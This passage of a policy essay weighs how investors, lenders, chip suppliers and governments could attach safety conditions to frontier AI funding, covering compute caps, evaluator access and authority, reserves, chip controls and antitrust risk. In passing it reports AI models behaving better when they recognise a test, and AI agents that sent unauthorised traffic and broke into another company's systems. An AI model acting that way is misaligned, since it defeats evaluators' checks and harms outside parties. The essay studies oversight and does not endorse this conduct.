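Some investors also do not want to restrain the developer. Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, which put roughly $1.5 billion into Anthropic before it listed, told Reuters that "the vast amount of value will accrue to whoever is at the frontier", according to Prothom Alo. An investor who believes this would expect a condition that slowed Anthropic to remove the reason for owning it. Invesco's *Are we slowing down AI progress?* treats slower development as a threat to one of the two main sources of demand for computing power, and doubts that developers are serious about slowing down. Invesco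 is hardly neutral because it manages money invested in the boom, but the others who would have to join a boycott are not neutral either.

A very large pension fund might reason differently, because it has investments across the whole economy and would lose money from a disaster anywhere in it. Suppose a fund with $1 trillion believes that a successful boycott would reduce the chance of losing half its portfolio by one percentage point. That reduction would be worth $5 billion to the fund, about three times the profit from defecting.

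But the same fund already has large holdings in AI companies. Caldecott (2026), in *What do investors believe about AI?*, calculates that seven companies tied to AI make up about a fifth of the MSCI World share index. If the boycott lowered the value of those holdings by 5%, the fund would lose $10 billion. Including the forgone profit, it would gain from refusing only if it thought the boycott reduced the chance of disaster by at least 2.3 percentage points. Caldecott adds that few investors have worked out what they believe about AI, so most could not say whether they expect a reduction that large.

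### What a condition could require

A funder with enough leverage still needs a condition that somebody can check. A compute cap, which limits the arithmetic operations used in training, is the easiest to express as a number. Investors cannot count those operations, but the company running the data centre can estimate them from how many chips the training run used and for how long. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could therefore check a cap on their customers better than any pension fund, although no outsider would be checking the models they train themselves.

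A developer could obey a cap and still get the capability the cap was meant to prevent. It might move work into a later stage of training that the contract does not count, or let a finished model run for longer on each question. It will also learn to do more with the same computation. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, a developer held at 10^26 operations for two years could build a model that would have needed 9 × 10^26 at the start. A cap therefore has to fall over time to keep its effect, and a developer would resist signing a contract with such a cap.

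When funding is conditional on an outside evaluation, a specialist must get access to the model and report to the funder. A developer can technically meet this condition by hiring a friendly evaluator, granting little access or submitting an older version of the model. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a measure that would reveal poor access. It multiplies each hour of testing by one weight for the tester's independence and another for access, which ranges from 1.0 for testers who can examine the model's internals to 0.2 for those who can only send it questions. A thousand hours of questions from fully independent testers would therefore count as 200 hours. The weights are illustrative, and no weighting can correct for the fact that some models behave better when they recognise a test.

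*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators also need the authority to stop certain actions, such as the release of a model above a stated capability level. A common fund would pay the evaluators, so that no developer pays the people who check its work. The person with the power to stop an action would not report to the chief executive, so that the developer could not dismiss them. The paper warns that exceptions in an evaluator's contract can grow to cover the parts that matter. A funder reviewing such a contract should ask who can fire the evaluator.

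Anyone can check whether a developer has published a safety plan, but the plan can be vague, and the developer can weaken it later. Rosenbacke and colleagues would accept an answer about safety only if it names the person responsible, a date and a measurable number, and describes a power to stop that somebody has used or tested. A developer that has never tested the power would have to admit it. A lender could also fix the plan as it stood when the loan was signed and require consent before any change, as lenders already do for financial promises.

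A required pause at a given capability level would restrain a developer most directly, but it is the hardest of these terms to enforce. Someone has to choose the test, run it on the newest model and decide what counts as reaching the level. The developer could delay the test, set the level so high that no model reaches it, or stop selling a model but keep using it internally to build the next one. Whoever checks compliance would need to work inside the company.

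Inside access does not guarantee that a problem will be understood quickly either. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. By then the agents had broken into another company's systems. A shareholder relying on quarterly reports would have learned of the problem even later.

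Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a rule that would suit payment in tranches. Each developer would state in advance which checks on one model it must finish before taking the next major step. A funder could hold back an instalment until an outsider confirmed that the checks were done. This would give the developer a financial reason to finish them, and the funder would not have to judge how dangerous the model was.

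### Investors as a check on developers

*Who Can Say No?* proposes a role for investors that does not require any developer to slow down. It calls for developers, funders, regulators and users of AI to state publicly who inside the organisation can stop a system, who outside it checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. Funds would publish which companies had answered, vote their shares accordingly, and refuse to hold companies that had not answered. Later, funders, insurers and cloud companies would make outside supervision a condition of doing business.

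Publishing answers requires little of developers, so investors could probably obtain them from most. Enforcement is harder. The paper says that investors have bet on speed and will not let the companies slow down, and it concedes that contracts will bind only willing developers. Its case rests largely on fifty older institutions, from referees to bank supervisors, which it calls "principles, not proof". Three of its four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

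The paper does have a useful idea for the problem of going first. Its binding stops on training would take effect only once a set number of developers had signed, much as a treaty takes effect only after enough countries ratify it. Funders could do the same, with each pledge to refuse taking effect only once the pledges covered more than half of the money investors were willing to provide in the earlier example, so that nobody would have to refuse alone. Funders would be tempted to defect again as soon as the boycott began, so the pledge would also need a penalty.

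Alex Friedman, a former finance chief of the Gates Foundation, proposes a more ambitious agreement in *How Many AI Regulators Has the Pope?* (2026), a column reprinted by Nepal News. Under his "capital compact", sovereign wealth funds, public pension funds and endowments would make their funding conditional on standards of AI oversight and apply the same terms to the asset managers they hire. A neutral nonprofit would collect data on each member's exposure, and companies in the riskiest fields would need independent safety audits. Friedman runs Novata, which sells data services to private investors, so he might benefit from new reporting rules.

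By Friedman's count, these institutions control more than $75 trillion, so a $65 billion round would take less than 0.1% of their money. If investors were willing to put just 1% of the total, or $750 billion, into a developer, a boycott would have to withhold over 91% of that $750 billion to leave the round short. The compact would work better if it reached venture fund managers, because pension money is harder to replace in venture funds.

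Friedman's precedents are also mixed. The Sullivan Principles, a code of conduct for American companies in apartheid South Africa, won support from large investors after 1977. But Leon Sullivan, who wrote them, renounced them in 1987 and called for companies to leave. Friedman argues that his compact would last longer than recent climate coalitions because it concerns financial risk rather than values. But those coalitions also described their purpose as managing financial risk, and many members left when politicians threatened them.

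Friedman is least convincing when he says that the compact carries no antitrust risk. American antitrust law lets one investor refuse a deal for almost any reason, but agreements among competing investors to refuse it face much stricter scrutiny. Good intentions may not protect such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society claimed that cheap bids would endanger the public. Friedman compares his nonprofit to the Insurance Services Office, which pools data for insurers. But that office was a defendant when American states accused insurers of a boycott to restrict the cover available, and in 1993 the Supreme Court let part of the case go ahead.

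Investors can expect such lawsuits. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shares in coal companies to reduce coal production. The firms denied it, but a federal judge let most of the case proceed in August 2025. Members of the compact could publish common benchmarks fairly safely, but jointly refusing to fund a developer until it trained fewer models would look much more like the conduct alleged in the Texas case.

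### Reserves against AI risk

Banking rules suggest another approach, because regulators require banks to fund themselves partly with shareholders' money and to hold more of it against riskier loans. Mehta adapts this idea to AI, but his "buffers" are mostly extra testing, audits and limits on what a model may do. He would set them partly with a rough measure of how much damage a misaligned model could cause:

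exposure = C × A × R,

where C is the computation used in training, A is how independently the model can act and R is how widely organisations use it, with A and R scaled from 0 to 1. Doubling a model's reach doubles its exposure and so calls for stricter controls. Controls would also tighten across the industry when capabilities were rising unusually fast.

A government could instead require developers to hold money in reserve. Suppose a developer with annual sales of $81 billion had to set aside 20% of sales for a poorly understood model but only 5% for one that had passed thorough checks. Passing the checks would free about $12 billion. If tying up money costs 10% a year, the developer would save about $1.2 billion annually, enough to pay for a great deal of safety research. These percentages are invented, and a regulator would struggle to justify any particular ones.

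Such a rule would apply to Alphabet as much as to OpenAI, because it would be a legal duty rather than a funder's condition. This is a large advantage over every other proposal that works through finance. But a bank's reserve works because it covers losses, and no reserve could compensate for the loss of human control over AI, so the rule would depend on the incentive alone. It would also need a government willing to impose it. Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot in the United States, because the agencies that would run his system have no power to make AI companies report or to enforce controls on them.

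### Putting computing power first

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI, would start with chips. Under his plan, governments would ban training runs above a set size, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips as they leave the factory. They would also restrict research that undermined the limit and let rival states verify that everyone complied. Barnett thinks this is possible because a few factories make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips.

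Barnett's argument also implies that the timing of a financial condition matters. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, other governments may be unable to verify that it has deleted every copy. Withdrawing funding then can make the next model harder to build, but it cannot contain the existing one.

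This does not mean anybody has compared finance with chip controls and found it worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists levers other than computing power and security as a research question on which very little work exists.

Governments can attach conditions to chips as well as to money. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that governments allow only companies that accept oversight to assemble enough chips for a frontier training run. A rich company could not avoid the oversight by spending its own money, because it would still need the chips. Belfield found that many steps in making AI chips involve one to three companies, whereas the nuclear goods that exporters agree to control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

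Falling training costs threaten both approaches. If a capability costs $1 billion to reach today and the cost falls by two-thirds each year, it will cost about $37 million in three years. At the fastest rate Barnett cites, it would cost less than $300,000 in two years. A venture fund or a mid-sized company could then pay for what now takes a consortium. Withholding money can therefore delay a capability, but each year more funders would have to refuse.

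### The objection that rivals would gain

President Trump has rejected the need for new AI rules and called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). The concern about China applies even if the risks are real. If American funders slow American developers while Chinese developers carry on, someone will still build the dangerous models, and the United States will have less say over how they are built. Amodei wants the industry to slow down but, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, accepts that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can do so.

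How much a condition would help China depends on what it requires. Suppose American developers lead by six months. A six-week delay would use up a quarter of that lead, and a two-year pause would use up all of it. Better security might even preserve the lead, because a rival that cannot steal a developer's model weights, the files that contain a trained model, has to train its own. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed training its next model partly to better protect its weights. Funders who fear China have good reason to demand strong security, even if they oppose any limit on capability.

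American rivals create a more immediate problem. A condition that slowed only developers that are short of money would move customers and researchers to companies such as Alphabet, which funders can barely influence. Frontier development might then continue just as fast and be harder to restrain.

### A funding drought

Investors have more leverage when money is scarce, because each remaining funder matters more. OpenAI came close to this position in the autumn of 2026. If it needed $20 billion and willing funders would supply $22 billion, an investor providing $2.2 billion of that could leave it short by refusing. An investor that sets its own terms is also far less likely to face an antitrust case than a group that sets terms together.

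Periods of scarce funding can pass quickly. When Anthropic listed, the Nasdaq share index had fallen more than 11% since early October, according to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026), but Anthropic still sold more shares than it had planned. Investors would need to write their conditions before funding became scarce, and to care about safety when most of them were worried about losing money.

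A developer short of money might turn to a Gulf state or sell itself to a hyperscaler, and either could fund its training without imposing the investment condition. The developer could also save money by training a smaller model with better methods. A global funding shortage would restrain development more, because it would affect most developers at once, but hyperscalers and China's state-backed developers would feel it least.

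### A public rescue or guarantee

A government that rescued a failing AI developer would have more leverage than any private investor. It would be the only funder left and could demand access to the models. Antitrust law would hardly matter, because the government would not need to coordinate with competitors. When the American government rescued General Motors in 2009, it rejected the company's first recovery plan and made the chief executive resign.

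Guaranteeing AI developers' loans would give the government leverage over them before a crisis. Investors who financed Anthropic's leased chips accepted interest rates 2.75 percentage points lower where Broadcom guaranteed the debt. A similar reduction on $100 billion of loans would save a developer $2.75 billion a year, which might be enough to make it accept outside supervision. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the possibility of a government guarantee for chip financing, but she withdrew the remark after criticism.

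Such conditions last only as long as the company needs the support. Several American banks repaid their 2008 rescue money within a year, partly to escape limits on executives' pay. The government would also have reasons to be lenient, because it would be rescuing the developer to protect the economy or to stay ahead of China. Falling training costs would matter more to the rescued company's competitors, who could later reach the same capability without accepting any terms.

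### Joint action by chip and cloud companies

The many-funder formula also applies to chips. Suppose a developer needs a million chips and suppliers could provide 1.25 million. A supplier that controls more than a fifth of that supply can leave the developer short on its own. Hyperscalers buy most of their advanced chips or have other companies make them, so a few manufacturers could restrict companies that no bank could influence by refusing to supply them.

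The suppliers have little reason to cut off a developer. They would lose sales, and some would also lose on their investments. WKNO reports that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies expected to buy into Anthropic's $26 billion private share sale. Google and Microsoft also compete with the developers they supply, so an agreement between them to cut off a customer would be an obvious antitrust target, even if they cited safety as the reason.

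A government could remove the antitrust obstacle by ordering the restriction on chips through export licences. In the United States, the Defense Production Act also lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. South Korea's suppliers cooperated because their governments took part, and joint action over chips would probably need government involvement too. China would respond by spending more on its own chip industry. Better training methods would gradually reduce the number of chips a developer needs, so the suppliers' power is greatest now.

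### Loans for states that accept limits

Governments could also offer finance to countries that agree to limits on AI. Belfield suggested letting countries import advanced chips only if international inspectors had approved their regulation of frontier AI. A development bank could add loans for power stations and data centres, releasing the money in instalments as inspectors confirmed that the data centres were not being used for prohibited training. A loan between governments would raise few antitrust problems.

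Conditional loans could stop developers from escaping American or Chinese rules by training elsewhere, but they would not restrain the United States or China, which can pay for their own data centres. Threats to cut aid seem to have worked better on governments that had not yet started a nuclear weapons programme, which gives some grounds for optimism. A country with no frontier developer gives up little by promising not to host a dangerous training run.

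China could offer similar loans without the limits, as Pakistan's other backers did when American aid stopped. Buying restraint would also become more expensive as training became cheaper. While a frontier run needs tens of thousands of chips, lenders can concentrate on the few countries able to host one. If a few hundred chips were enough, almost any country could host a run, and inspectors would have to search ordinary office buildings for the chips.
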